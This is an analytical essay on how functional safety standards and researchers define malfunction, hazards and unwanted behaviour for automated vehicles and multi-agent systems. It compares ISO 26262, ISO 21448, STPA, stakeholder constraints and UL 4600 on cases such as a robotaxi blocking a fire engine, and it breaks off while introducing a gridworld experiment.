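# Defining malfunction for systems whose behaviour is not fixed at design time

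## How safety engineering defines malfunction when behaviour is specified in advance

Safety engineering is the discipline of working out how a technical system could hurt people and building it so that it seldom does. Functional safety is the branch that deals with electronics and software going wrong, such as when brakes apply themselves or an infusion pump delivers ten times the intended dose. The main standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 as an adaptation of the cross-industry standard IEC 61508, and revised in 2018.

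Safety engineering depends on being able to tell when a system has malfunctioned. The usual test is whether the system did something its designers did not intend. This test works well for a brake or an airbag, but it is harder to apply to systems that choose, learn or assemble their behaviour while running, because nobody has written down what they should do in each situation.

### The chain of definitions

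The vocabulary part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), builds the idea of safety out of small definitions that lean on one another. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, lay out the core of the chain. Starting from the bottom, it runs:

- Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health.
- Severity is an estimate of how much harm one or more people could suffer in a potentially hazardous event.
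- Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the "item", which is the standard's word for the system under analysis.
- Malfunctioning behaviour is a "failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent".
- An operational situation is a scenario that can occur during a vehicle's life.
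- A hazardous event is a hazard combined with an operational situation.
- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that people judge unacceptable in the context by valid societal moral concepts.

Elsewhere in safety engineering a hazard is any potential source of harm, but in ISO 26262 the harm has to come from a malfunction. The pairing of hazard with situation is just as important, because a car whose brakes clamp shut in a locked garage has malfunctioned without endangering anyone. Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues write in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) that malfunctioning behaviour cannot cause harm without a scene for the vehicle to operate in.

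Three more terms describe how a malfunction arises inside the machine. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, an error is a difference between a computed or measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect. In an example from *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015), a programmer forgets to initialise a variable (fault), the variable takes a wrong value at runtime (error), and a component sends that value to an actuator (failure).

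### Brakes that apply themselves

Suppose the actuator is a brake and the programmer's uninitialised variable holds the requested brake pressure. If the variable starts with a large value, the car brakes hard although neither the driver nor any stability function has requested braking. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a full analysis of such a brake system for the US road safety regulator, lists "potential unintended vehicle deceleration" as one of the hazards.

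An analyst then pairs the hazard with situations and rates each pair on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability) and rates how likely the vehicle is to be in the situation, not how often the brake fails. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and rates whether people, including the driver, passengers and bystanders, can avert the harm by reacting in time.

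The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The rule amounts to addition. S3, E4 and C3 add up to ten and give ASIL D; nine gives C, eight gives B, seven gives A. Anything lower gets the label QM, for quality management, and ordinary good practice is enough. A plausible set of ratings for the self-applying brake, though a real team would argue over every one of them, looks like this:

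| Situation when the brakes apply | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, lorry close behind | S3 | E3 | C3 | ASIL C |
| Icy bend on a mountain road | S3 | E2 | C3 | ASIL B |
| Town street at 30 km/h, car behind | S1 | E4 | C2 | ASIL A |
| Standing at a red light | S0 | E4 | C0 | no ASIL |

The malfunction is the same in all four rows. The analyst then writes a safety goal, say "the vehicle must not brake without a request", and gives it the highest level in the table, ASIL C. Engineers derive requirements for the sensors, software and power supply from this goal, and test against them. This is laborious work. Becker and colleagues derived eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements for one fairly ordinary brake system.

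The ratings are less objective than they look because they depend on how finely the analyst divides driving situations. Splitting "motorway, lorry close behind" into motorway at night, motorway in rain and so on makes each situation rarer, so the exposure rating drops from E3 to E2 and ASIL C becomes ASIL B, even though the brakes are unchanged. Bagschik and colleagues warn of this effect and chose coarse descriptions to avoid it.

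### The assumption underneath

The analysis did not consider whether braking was a good idea. If the driver brakes hard for no reason in front of a lorry, the brakes do what their designers intended, so nothing has malfunctioned under the chain of definitions. The part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) that contains the hazard analysis deliberately excludes the systems' nominal performance, which is how well they do their job when nothing is wrong with them.

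Koopman and Widen explicitly state the assumption behind this, that a system that perfectly implements its design intent, including risk-reducing measures, will be safe. The assumption is fair for a brake controller. The intent fits into a sentence (apply pressure when, and only when, the pedal or a stability function requests it), engineers can check it in every state of the controller, and a human driver makes all the judgements about when to brake. Trapp finds the same principle across safety standards generally and calls it reasonable: one can only certify what one completely knows and understands.

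This assumption weakens quickly when there is no driver. Koopman and Widen list a United States recall of a driving automation system that its makers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Nothing in the system had failed and the behaviour was intended, so judged against design intent it was not malfunctioning behaviour, and therefore not a hazard as ISO 26262 defines one. The regulator's recall still treated it as a safety defect. ISO 21448, a companion standard, addresses part of this gap with a different definition of hazard. FAME's *Malfunctioning behaviour* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, still defines the term by design intent and applies it to the components and systems of an automated driving system.

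### Situations, scenarios and a delivery vehicle

ISO 26262 explains "operational situation" as a kind of scenario, but people who work on automated driving need to distinguish situations from scenarios. A situation is the state of the system's surroundings that bears on whether a behaviour is safe, such as a child on the kerb, a wet road or a van hiding the crossing. A scenario is a sequence of situations over time, with the actions and events that connect them, such as the child stepping out, the vehicle braking and the van pulling away. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) object to the standard's wording on similar grounds in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. They also tie "situation" to what one traffic participant perceives, and use "scene" for the objective snapshot.

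The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to function. Conventional vehicles have similar limits, but a person enforces them, as when a pilot decides not to take off in a storm. A driverless vehicle has to detect that it has left its ODD and then respond acceptably. Koopman and Widen consider detecting the departure harder than stopping the vehicle, and give the example of sudden torrential rain on a day with a sunny forecast.

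A small driverless delivery vehicle can illustrate these terms. It is about the size of a quad bike, carries parcels but no people, and drives on town streets at up to 25 km/h. A trained neural network recognises people and objects in its camera images. The vehicle plans its own path and speed, and can exchange radio messages with traffic lights and other vehicles. Its operational design domain covers streets with a speed limit of 30 km/h, in daylight or under street lighting, without snow or heavy rain.

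The closest real analysis on public record is probably the one by Stolte and colleagues. Their unmanned vehicle follows a road maintenance crew along the hard shoulder of German motorways, at no more than 12 km/h, to shield the workers from traffic. Because there is no driver, controllability is rated for the surrounding road users. The team rated the goal of detecting obstacles and stopping for them as only QM, because the people involved can generally cope with such a slow vehicle. That reasoning would not apply on a town street, where the obstacle may be a toddler and the vehicle is twice as fast.

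The conventional method stayed workable because the team narrowed the vehicle's task, an option the delivery vehicle does not have. The original plan was for the vehicle to pull out into the right-hand lane and drive around obstacles on the shoulder, but the project dropped this as too challenging for its resources. The remaining behaviour can almost be written down in full: follow the leading vehicle, stay on the shoulder, otherwise stop. Even so, the experts needed several rounds to make the analysis consistent, and they warn that expert knowledge alone might miss scenarios.

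### Four ways behaviour escapes the design

The delivery vehicle encounters a fire hose across the street. It could stop, drive over the hose, turn round or mount the pavement. Its designers gave it rules and numerical penalties for choosing between manoeuvres, but they never considered hoses. It stops in its lane, which is usually the cautious choice, and blocks a second fire engine. Similar incidents have happened often. Koopman and Widen report that emergency responders in San Francisco counted at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and later 74, although nobody showed definitively that any of these cases had harmed a person.

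The definition of *operational situation* still covers a hose in the road, which can occur during a vehicle's life. But the analyst needs a list of such situations to pair with hazards, and on open streets that list is endless. Koopman and Widen add that the dangerous situations may be heavy-tailed, meaning that there are a very large number of hazards that are each very rare. An analyst can't assign an exposure class to a situation that nobody has thought of, or look up what the designers intended the vehicle to do in it.

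An engineer writes a brake controller line by line, but the delivery vehicle's image recognition is learned from examples, and no document states what it should output for each possible image. Koopman and Widen note that if the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, the system may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

In this case, the term *failure* no longer applies, and neither does the first half of the definition of malfunctioning behaviour. There is an error, because the true value is "person" and the computed value is something else. But a failure requires a fault, which is an abnormal condition, and an inspection of the network would find none, because its parameters are the ones that training produced and the hardware is sound. The other half of the definition, "unintended behaviour", still applies, since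 the designers wanted the vehicle to detect workers, but mostly in hindsight. Before the incident, no specification included a line about yellow jackets for a tester to check.

Trapp illustrates the difficulty of joining with unknown systems with a crossroad assistant, in which cars that meet at a junction link up by radio and agree on who goes first. None of them could provide this function alone. If the group consists of the delivery vehicle and a van and a bus from two other makers, each maker has tested its own vehicle thoroughly but has never met the others. Trapp argues that safe systems do not necessarily form a safe system of systems, because many problems first arise at integration. Here, integration happens at the junction, and no one in charge knows the whole system. Self-adaptation raises a related difficulty inside a single vehicle. If the delivery vehicle retunes its own braking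 as the pads wear, it makes a change at runtime that a developer would have had to treat as a design change, with an impact analysis and fresh verification. Trapp notes that IEC 61508 rules out even milder measures, such as moving software to other hardware after a hardware fault.

In these cases, the chain lacks a stable *item*. Design intent is always someone's intent for a particular system. The three vehicles at the junction form a system for perhaps ten seconds, and nobody designed that system. The self-tuned vehicle had designers, but they did not assess the configuration now on the road.

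Vehicles can together produce behaviour that none of them has alone, even if they are not linked to each other. Koopman and Widen recount several mass strandings of robotaxis, including one on a street unrelated to a concert that observers blamed for overloading the mobile phone network. If twenty delivery vehicles lost their connections in the same way, each would halt as its designers intended, but together they could block ambulances from reaching a neighbourhood.

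The ISO 26262 definition of *hazard* excludes this case, because it only covers hazards caused by a malfunctioning item, and all twenty items are working. Severity is not much help either, because one stationary vehicle on one street injures nobody. The potential source of harm is the pattern across the vehicles, which engineers call emergent, a word that is itself hard to define precisely. Designers can write rules against patterns they already know about. Koopman and Widen, for example, suggest that a robotaxi should keep out of a road where another has already got stuck. An analyst examining a single vehicle function by function would have had little reason to think of that rule.

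## Deciding what counts as unwanted behaviour without a complete specification

Unwanted behaviour is behaviour that should not occur in a given situation, whether or not any specification forbids it. When no specification covers a situation, engineers need another criterion for deciding whether the system did the wrong thing. At least five criteria are in use or have been proposed, and they give conflicting results in fairly ordinary cases.

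Three cases help to compare them. In the first, a robotaxi stops in its lane to avoid a crash and blocks a fire engine. This case is modelled on the San Francisco incidents that Koopman and Widen report.

Koopman and Widen also report a real accident in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then lost track of the pedestrian and steered the car to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. The company tried to present this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen are not persuaded, because the car moved off before the pedestrian had been located.

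The last case is hypothetical and harmless. At dawn, on an empty street, a small delivery vehicle moves half a metre to the left around the shadow of a lamp post, then returns to its path. It crosses no road markings and breaks no traffic rules, but nobody at the company that made it expected it to do this.

### Behaviour that can injure someone

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), deals with vehicles that cause harm although they contain no fault. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". The definition in the older ISO 26262 is the same, except that the harm is caused by "malfunctioning behaviour of the item". Under ISO 21448, an analyst can therefore start from what the whole vehicle does on the road, without first finding a departure from the design.

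If there is no fault, the cause is a functional insufficiency, and ISO recognises two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as one that omits an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range. Either kind stays dormant until a triggering condition activates it, which is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off the harmful reaction. (Both definitions also cover a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse, for instance a driver who falls asleep while supposedly supervising the car.)

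One accident in Koopman and Widen's collection fits this vocabulary well. A robotaxi was following an articulated bus, a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi's software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, and the car drove into the back half. No part of the car had broken, but its tracking method had a performance insufficiency, and the articulated bus was the triggering condition.

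This definition is incomplete, however, because the standard uses the phrase "hazardous behaviour" many times without defining it, as Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*. They define it, roughly translated, as a concrete action of the vehicle that entails at least one hazard, develops over time, and is perceptible from outside as movement or dynamic behaviour. They distinguish this from an error inside the vehicle. For example, if a controller sends the wrong command to the brakes, that is an unsafe control action, and the hazardous behaviour is the car continuing to roll.

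The two definitions are circular, because a hazard is a source of harm that hazardous behaviour causes, and hazardous behaviour is an action that brings a hazard with it. Graubohm and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by writing down the hazard first. They choose "coming closer to pedestrians than an appropriate minimum distance", although someone still has to decide how many metres are appropriate. From this hazard they derive two hazardous behaviours: failing to brake to a standstill for a pedestrian in the lane, and swinging out of the lane towards a pedestrian nearby.

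The dragged pedestrian is easy to judge by this criterion, but the delayed fire engine is harder. The vehicle in that case is standing still, and ISO calls such a stop a "minimal risk condition", a state that reduces risk when the vehicle cannot finish its trip. A note compares this condition to the safe state of functional safety. The standard also defines harm as injury to people, as ISO 26262 does. An analyst could argue that delaying a fire engine will eventually injure somebody, but Koopman and Widen read the standard as generally assuming that losses come from crashes.

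Hindsight is also a problem. In ISO's notes, a functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour by definition, and engineers can call it "potential" until they have established the link. That link is easy to establish after an accident, but beforehand a missing line about articulated buses is one of a great many missing lines. Judging the designers by what happened next is therefore unfair, whether it blames them for an accident or excuses them because they were lucky.

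One remedy is to fix a physical limit in advance. ISO allows an acceptance criterion to consist of physical parameters that define when a behaviour counts as hazardous. In the standard's example, a lane-keeping assistant intervenes when it should not, and engineers might compare the resulting sideways deviation with that caused by a gust of wind. The comparison works because experience shows that drivers can control the car in a gust. The delivery vehicle has no driver, so its makers would need another reference, perhaps the amount of wobble that cyclists tolerate from passing cars. Once they have chosen a limit, they can judge the swerve around the shadow without considering whether anyone was there.

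### States that lead to loss

Nancy Leveson's definition of hazard deals with hindsight more directly. It underlies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis used to find control actions that are unsafe in a given context. In the *STPA Handbook* version (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss if it meets a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. A loss means losing anything stakeholders value and are not prepared to give up, such as a life, a vehicle, a mission, a reputation or a clean river.

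The worst-case clause separates the hazard from the outcome. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas and the wind carries it away from the town, nobody is hurt, but the release was still a hazard. The same reasoning can apply to the dragged pedestrian, where the hazardous state is "the vehicle is moving while the position of a person it has struck is unknown". That state would have been just as hazardous if the pedestrian had rolled clear, so the verdict depends little on how unusual the actual sequence of events was.

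Taken literally, the clause covers far too many states, since nearly any state leads to a loss in a bad enough environment. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example "aircraft in flight". An aircraft in flight can crash, but preventing flight would defeat the aircraft's purpose. The handbook therefore adds that a hazard must be a state to be prevented, not one the system has to be in to do its job.

This addition reintroduces some design intent, because somebody has to say what the system's job is, but much less than ISO 26262 needs. The designers of the delivery vehicle can't list every situation on a town street, but they can probably list the states they never want it to be in. The handbook recommends grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

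Each of those few entries should name the system, the condition and the losses it can lead to. The handbook warns against words such as "unsafe" and "unintended", because "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" doesn't tell the analyst what to look for, whereas "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" does. The warning applies to ISO 26262, whose definition of malfunctioning behaviour relies on the word "unintended". The handbook also tells analysts not to assume that the specified functions are safe and correct. A pilot in full control of a working aircraft can fly it into a mountain, and an analysis that only looks for technical failures may miss this.

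The people who design or operate the system must also be able to control whether a hazard occurs. Engineers can control whether a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material, though not which way the wind carries it. The makers of a robotaxi can control where it stops, though not where a fire breaks out or which route the fire engine takes. "The vehicle obstructs an emergency vehicle" is therefore a valid hazard, provided that somebody has listed the corresponding loss. Under the handbook's method, stakeholders identify the losses before the analysis begins. The handbook gives users, producers, customers and operators as examples of stakeholders, so a fire brigade, which is none of these, could easily be overlooked.

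Whether the swerve involved a hazard depends on how the hazard is worded. If the hazard is "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from people and objects", then swerving on an empty street involved no hazard. If it is "the vehicle leaves its path without an obstacle in it", the swerve did involve a hazard, because in the worst case a cyclist would have been riding alongside. The second wording gives earlier warning but also more false alarms.

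### Constraints that other people set

Koopman and Widen want the definitions themselves to include the fire brigade. They propose to stop treating safety as the reduction of a single quantity, risk, and to treat it as meeting a set of constraints, some of which concern risk and some of which do not. Their main definitions are:

- A loss is any adverse outcome, including injury or death of people or animals, damage to property, the environment or the system itself, and "negative societal externalities", which are costs that fall on outsiders.
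- Risk combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with the importance of the consequences to stakeholders.
- A safety constraint is "a limitation imposed on risk or other aspects of the system by stakeholder requirements".
- A system is acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case", where a safety case is a structured argument backed by evidence.
- Safety engineering is the methodical process of ensuring that the system meets all its safety constraints throughout its life.

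They comment on the existing definition of malfunctioning rather than give a new one. In their view, an incident can occur because a vehicle moved dangerously or because it disrupted the traffic system around it while trying to avoid a crash. Their main example is robotaxis that block emergency vehicles after a safety shutdown. To prevent this, they suggest a constraint that a vehicle should pull out of the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk the vehicle's software calculates.

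The constraints can be legal or ethical, and can rule out behaviour that would reduce total harm. The car in Section 1 that was programmed to roll through stop signs might, hypothetically, have fewer rear-end collisions. Koopman and Widen think people would still regard it as unreasonably risky, because it automates breaking the law, and its maker would face a possible claim of negligent driving if the car hit a pedestrian it had not detected. In another of their hypotheticals, automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. To use invented figures, deaths might fall from 100 to 50 while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 40. This would be a large success in terms of total risk, but a constraint on who bears the risk would forbid it.

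The phrase "pattern of losses" covers cases where no single event looks serious. Of the 74 San Francisco incidents, 11 occurred near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district where emergency crews are unusually busy. An engineer who rates these incidents one at a time will probably rate most of them low.

Older definitions of a safety case cover safety "for a given application in a given environment". Koopman and Widen deliberately leave out the environment, so that a vehicle outside its operational design domain is still subject to the constraints and has to respond acceptably. A robotaxi company could no longer defend a bad reaction by showing that the street was outside the conditions it had designed for. The company may assign a human operator to enforce the operating limits, but then it has to explain this in the safety case.

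Norms therefore replace design intent as the standard for judging behaviour, but they are often too vague to check. "Give way to emergency vehicles" is unclear when a vehicle would have to cross a solid line or mount a kerb to do so. Koopman and Widen accept that making room sometimes requires departing from normal road usage. One norm can also override another. In one incident they discuss, a robotaxi entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was crossing on red with its siren, lights and horn on. The duty to yield overrode the permission given by the green light. A person who knows both rules can see this immediately, but software or a tester needs the order of precedence written out.

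Some requirements do not exist yet, such as those set by future case law, which Koopman and Widen mention. They consider it unreasonable to expect designers to assess every such risk before deployment. This is fair, but it means that a behaviour could be identified as unwanted only after a court has ruled on it, which is another kind of hindsight. They propose collecting feedback from the field and updating the system throughout its life.

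In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) want laws, standards and societal expectations to be represented formally or semi-formally, so that engineers can trace a required behaviour back to the norm it comes from. Their worked example suggests that much work remains. A vehicle drives past a row of parked cars, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane "at an inadequate speed that prevents timely deceleration". If the pedestrian's position and timing are known, a tester can use a stopping-distance formula to check whether a speed "prevents timely deceleration". But the vehicle cannot detect the pedestrian, so it has to drive as if someone might be there, and no traffic rule gives the speed for every gap between parked cars.

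### Risk above an accepted level

A numerical limit on risk might replace a norm that is too vague to check. On a risk-based account, a behaviour is unwanted when its risk in the present situation exceeds a level that people have agreed to accept. This suits systems that choose their own behaviour, because the same test applies to manoeuvres nobody anticipated. A later section covers how a system could estimate the risk while driving. Even with a perfect method of estimation, somebody would have to decide whose information it uses and what level of risk is acceptable.

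The dragged pedestrian shows why the information matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that after the collision there is a one in a hundred chance that the person is under the car, in which case pulling over would cause life-threatening injuries, and that waiting in the lane carries a one in ten thousand chance of an equally bad crash from behind. Pulling over is a hundred times riskier than waiting, so it is the wrong choice even if nobody turns out to be under the car. But the robotaxi's software had lost track of the pedestrian. If it put the chance of a person underneath at zero, pulling over was the safer option by its own calculation.

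A risk-based test avoids hindsight only if it uses what a competent observer could have known when the system acted. The system's own risk estimate is a poor substitute, because a defect in perception corrupts both the estimate and the behaviour being judged.

The accepted level of risk is even harder to specify. ISO defines an acceptance criterion as one that represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and its first example is a rate of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, with no value given for X. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a week-long seminar of safety specialists, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) note that the standard has no guidance on how safe is safe enough. Even with a number, an accident rate would not determine whether a particular behaviour is acceptable, because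 it describes a fleet over millions of kilometres, and a fleet can stay well within its rate while one of its cars does something indefensible.

Standards also differ on who may set the acceptable level of risk. Koopman and Widen compare ISO 26262, which relies on societal moral concepts, with a United States military standard, under which a designated authority accepts the risk. They also discuss an industry white paper on automated driving, under which a risk is acceptable if the developing company accepts it and it meets legal and social criteria. British military practice requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Koopman and Widen think this rule could be too strict for new technology. They think it could also be too lax, because there may be no practicable way to reduce a new kind of risk to a level that the people affected would accept.

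Companies often prefer to compare their vehicles with human drivers. This criterion, called positive risk balance, requires automated driving to be less risky than human driving. Koopman and Widen object that comparable baselines for the two are difficult to establish. The criterion also doesn't determine whether a particular behaviour is unwanted, because a vehicle can be safer than human drivers on average and still drag a pedestrian.

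Koopman and Widen quote a survey of safety terminology that recommends defining risk through the likelihood and effect of "unwanted behavior". Under that definition, using risk to decide which behaviour is unwanted would be circular. Definitions that start from harm or loss do not have this problem.

### Safety as the safety case defines it

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, does not set a level of acceptable risk. As Koopman and Widen summarise it, a system is safe if it has an "acceptable post-mitigation risk at the item level", as defined by its safety case. "Acceptable" means "sufficient to achieve the overall item risk as determined in the safety case". The people who write the safety case therefore decide what safe means for their system, and must argue convincingly that the system meets their definition.

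Because UL 4600 leaves the definition of loss open, developers can include property damage, environmental damage and harm to animals, which ISO 26262 does not. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle, since many individually tolerable hazards can together create too much risk. It also lists many things developers might otherwise overlook, and requires them to monitor safety performance indicators after deployment. If a measured indicator contradicts a claim in the safety case, the developers know that part of their argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

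The weakness of relying on a safety case is that the developer usually writes it and also wants to sell the vehicle. A safety case that leaves out emergency services would be little help in judging the example of the blocked fire engine. Koopman and Widen's own definitions are partly an attempt to fix this. They keep the safety case but tie "acceptable" to constraints that stakeholders impose, including whom the safety must be acceptable to. They argue that interpreting the existing definitions generously would not be enough, because companies that mainly want to comply have a strong incentive to choose the interpretation that costs them least.

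### The yardsticks applied

The table shows the result of applying each yardstick's definition to the three cases. "Yes" means that the behaviour counts as a malfunction in the everyday sense. A specialist could argue for a different result in several places.

| Yardstick | Stops and blocks a fire engine | Pulls over with a pedestrian underneath | Swerves on an empty street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous behaviour (ISO 21448) | Unclear: the stop avoids a crash, and any injury comes indirectly through delay | Yes: the vehicle's movement injures a person, because its perception was inadequate | Only if the swerve exceeds a physical limit fixed beforehand |
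| State that leads to loss (Leveson) | Yes, if obstructing emergency vehicles is on the list of hazards | Yes, and it would be even if the pedestrian had rolled clear | No if the hazard is too little distance to people; yes if it is leaving the path |
| Broken constraint (Koopman and Widen) | Yes: it breaks the duty to clear the way and imposes a cost on outsiders | Yes: a vehicle must not move off before the person it struck is located | No, unless a constraint forbids erratic driving |
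| Risk above an accepted level | Depends on whether the people waiting for the fire engine are counted | Yes on a competent observer's estimate; possibly no on the vehicle's own | No: there was nobody to hurt |
| Safety case (UL 4600) | Depends on whether the safety case covers emergency services | Depends on its claims: one event does not settle the overall risk, but can refute a claim | No, unless the safety case claims that this does not happen |

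Under the old test of design intent in ISO 26262, the swerve counts as malfunctioning behaviour because it was unintended, while the intended stop in front of the fire engine does not. An engineer who relied on that test alone would investigate why the car swerved at a shadow but would not correct the behaviour that blocked the fire engine.

The yardsticks give different results for the fire engine because they count different people's losses. Better engineering won't settle whose losses should count. That has to be decided before the analysis starts, preferably with the fire brigade taking part. Each yardstick can then serve a different purpose. Leveson's definition is good for turning losses into a short list of states to prevent. Constraints can cover duties that hold regardless of calculated risk, such as not moving off after striking someone. A risk threshold is probably most useful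 in the remaining cases, where the vehicle has to choose between several lawful options.

Under most of the criteria, the swerve can count as harmless because the street was empty, but the same half-metre swerve would be dangerous next to a cyclist. The verdict of "harmless" therefore applies only to the swerve on an empty street.

### What a learned component changes

None of the five yardsticks mentions machine learning, and Nolte and colleagues argue that this is right. They take a narrow definition of an AI model from an ISO document on AI in road vehicles, which describes it as something that draws inferences from data "without being completely defined by human knowledge". They use this definition to ask which safety problems are due to AI and which come from operating a vehicle in an open world.

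They attribute a large share to the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation even if they write every line of the driving software by hand. In the example of the parked cars, the vehicle fails because nobody specified that hidden areas can contain pedestrians. This insufficiency of specification would cause the same collision in a conventional program. Developers can therefore analyse hazards at the level of behaviour before considering whether the cause would be a broken circuit, a weak sensor, a poorly trained network or a gap in the specification.

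AI makes a difference at the lower levels of the design. A network may have up to trillions of interacting parameters, so engineers cannot inspect it as they would a conventional design, and slight changes in its input can change its output significantly. Engineers also have to specify the training data, which conventional programs do not need. If hidden areas matter, the data have to contain them and perhaps label them. Nolte and colleagues present their example as hypothetical and leave out the risk assessment, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it.

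The argument is convincing about how to define unwanted behaviour, since a car running over a pedestrian is unwanted whatever kind of software is driving. It is less reassuring about proving that such behaviour will not occur. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that engineers have fault models for conventional hardware and software, which are tested theories of how these fail and therefore of what to check. Learned models have no comparable theory, and the report concludes that this limits them, for now, to functions whose failure people are prepared to accept. Another part of the report comes close to Nolte and colleagues' position. It argues that because safety is a property of the whole system, using AI for individual components should not radically change how engineers approach safety, although they need more rigour and some new methods. The two views are compatible if the definition of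 unwanted behaviour is kept separate from the evidence that a system avoids it.

Nolte and colleagues consider only systems that finish learning before they go on the road. They write that systems that keep learning without supervision during operation pose an additional category of challenges. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, deal with related systems, which adjust their own configuration as conditions change. Their example is a parcel robot that switches between settings for different pavements and weather. They apply Leveson's definition of hazard to the change itself. A new configuration is safe if adopting it does not lead or contribute to a hazardous state, and the steps of switching to it must not cause a hazard either.

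For a delivery vehicle that retunes its brakes as the pads wear, this means checking both the new setting and the transition to it, when the brakes might respond to neither the old setting nor the new one for half a second. The designers need to have listed the hazardous states, and the vehicle needs a way to establish, before it switches, that the new setting will not lead to one of them. The designers need not have approved the setting itself in advance, although the design-intent test would require that.

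## Recognising unwanted behaviour that arises from interaction between components

Two delivery vehicles from different makers meet in a street that parked cars have narrowed to one lane. Each maker requires its vehicle to deliver the parcel and to stop for oncoming traffic. Each vehicle stops and waits for the other to clear the gap, so the street is blocked. Neither vehicle has a defect, and either would have driven through if the other had not been there.

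A deadlock is a failure that arises from the interaction between processes. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues explain it in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)* with a seat reservation program. Some of its processes lock the payment record and then the seat record, while others lock them in the opposite order. Any number of processes of the same kind can run together without fault. If the two kinds run together, one process can hold the payment record and wait for the seat record while another holds the seat record and waits for the payment record, so both wait forever. Deadlock was a surprise when it first occurred, and it was fully explained only around 1970.

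### One intention, several specifications

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal account of how such failures arise. Their agents are components that choose their own actions, such as robots or vehicles. Designers start with a goal for the whole group. They can simulate what a set of joint actions leads to, but they usually cannot work backwards from the goal to the right action for each agent. They therefore write a separate specification for each agent, and then program or train the agent to meet it.

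| Symbol | Meaning | In the narrow street |
|---|---|---|
| F∗ | Intended global specification: a test of the whole system that comes out true or false | Both parcels arrive and the street stays passable |
| F̂ᵢ | Local specification of agent i, which approximates its share of F∗ | "Deliver the parcel and stop for oncoming traffic" |
| F̂ | All n local specifications together: F̂₁ ∧ … ∧ F̂ₙ, where ∧ means "and" | Each vehicle meets its own maker's specification |
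| πᵢ | Policy of agent i: the rule that turns what it observes into an action | One vehicle's driving software |
| π | Joint policy: π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ πₙ, where ⊗ means running the parts together | Both vehicles driving in the same street |
| M | Markov game: the model in which the designers write the task down | The map, the sensor data and the penalties |

The Markov game M consists of the set of agents D, the possible states of the world S, the possible observations Z, a function Ω that gives each agent its observation, the joint actions J, the probabilities T of moving from one state to the next, and the rewards R. Each agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The designers in effect write the local specifications by choosing the observations and rewards.

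The method approximates twice. The local specifications only approximate F∗, because no division into single-agent tasks captures everything the group should do. Each policy then approximates its local specification, and may meet it only most of the time. If a delivery vehicle scrapes a parked car, its policy has missed its local specification, and a test of that vehicle alone can reveal the problem. Altmann and colleagues reserve the word emergence for cases where the local specifications hold and the global one does not:

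F̂₁(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F̂ₙ(πₙ) is true, but F∗(π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ πₙ) is false.

An earlier definition in the paper, F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ), applies a single specification F to the group and to each agent alone. This inequality also holds when the group succeeds at something no member could do alone, such as two robots carrying a table. The definition is also awkward to apply, because "both parcels arrive" is not a sensible test of one vehicle. The later definition is more useful for safety.

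### Chasing coins

Altmann and colleagues tested the account in two gridworlds, which are simulated floors divided into square cells. Each gridworld contains two agents that can move up, down, left or right. The agents are meant to reach all the targets in as few steps as possible. An agent receives a reward of −1 for every step and +50 for every target it reaches.

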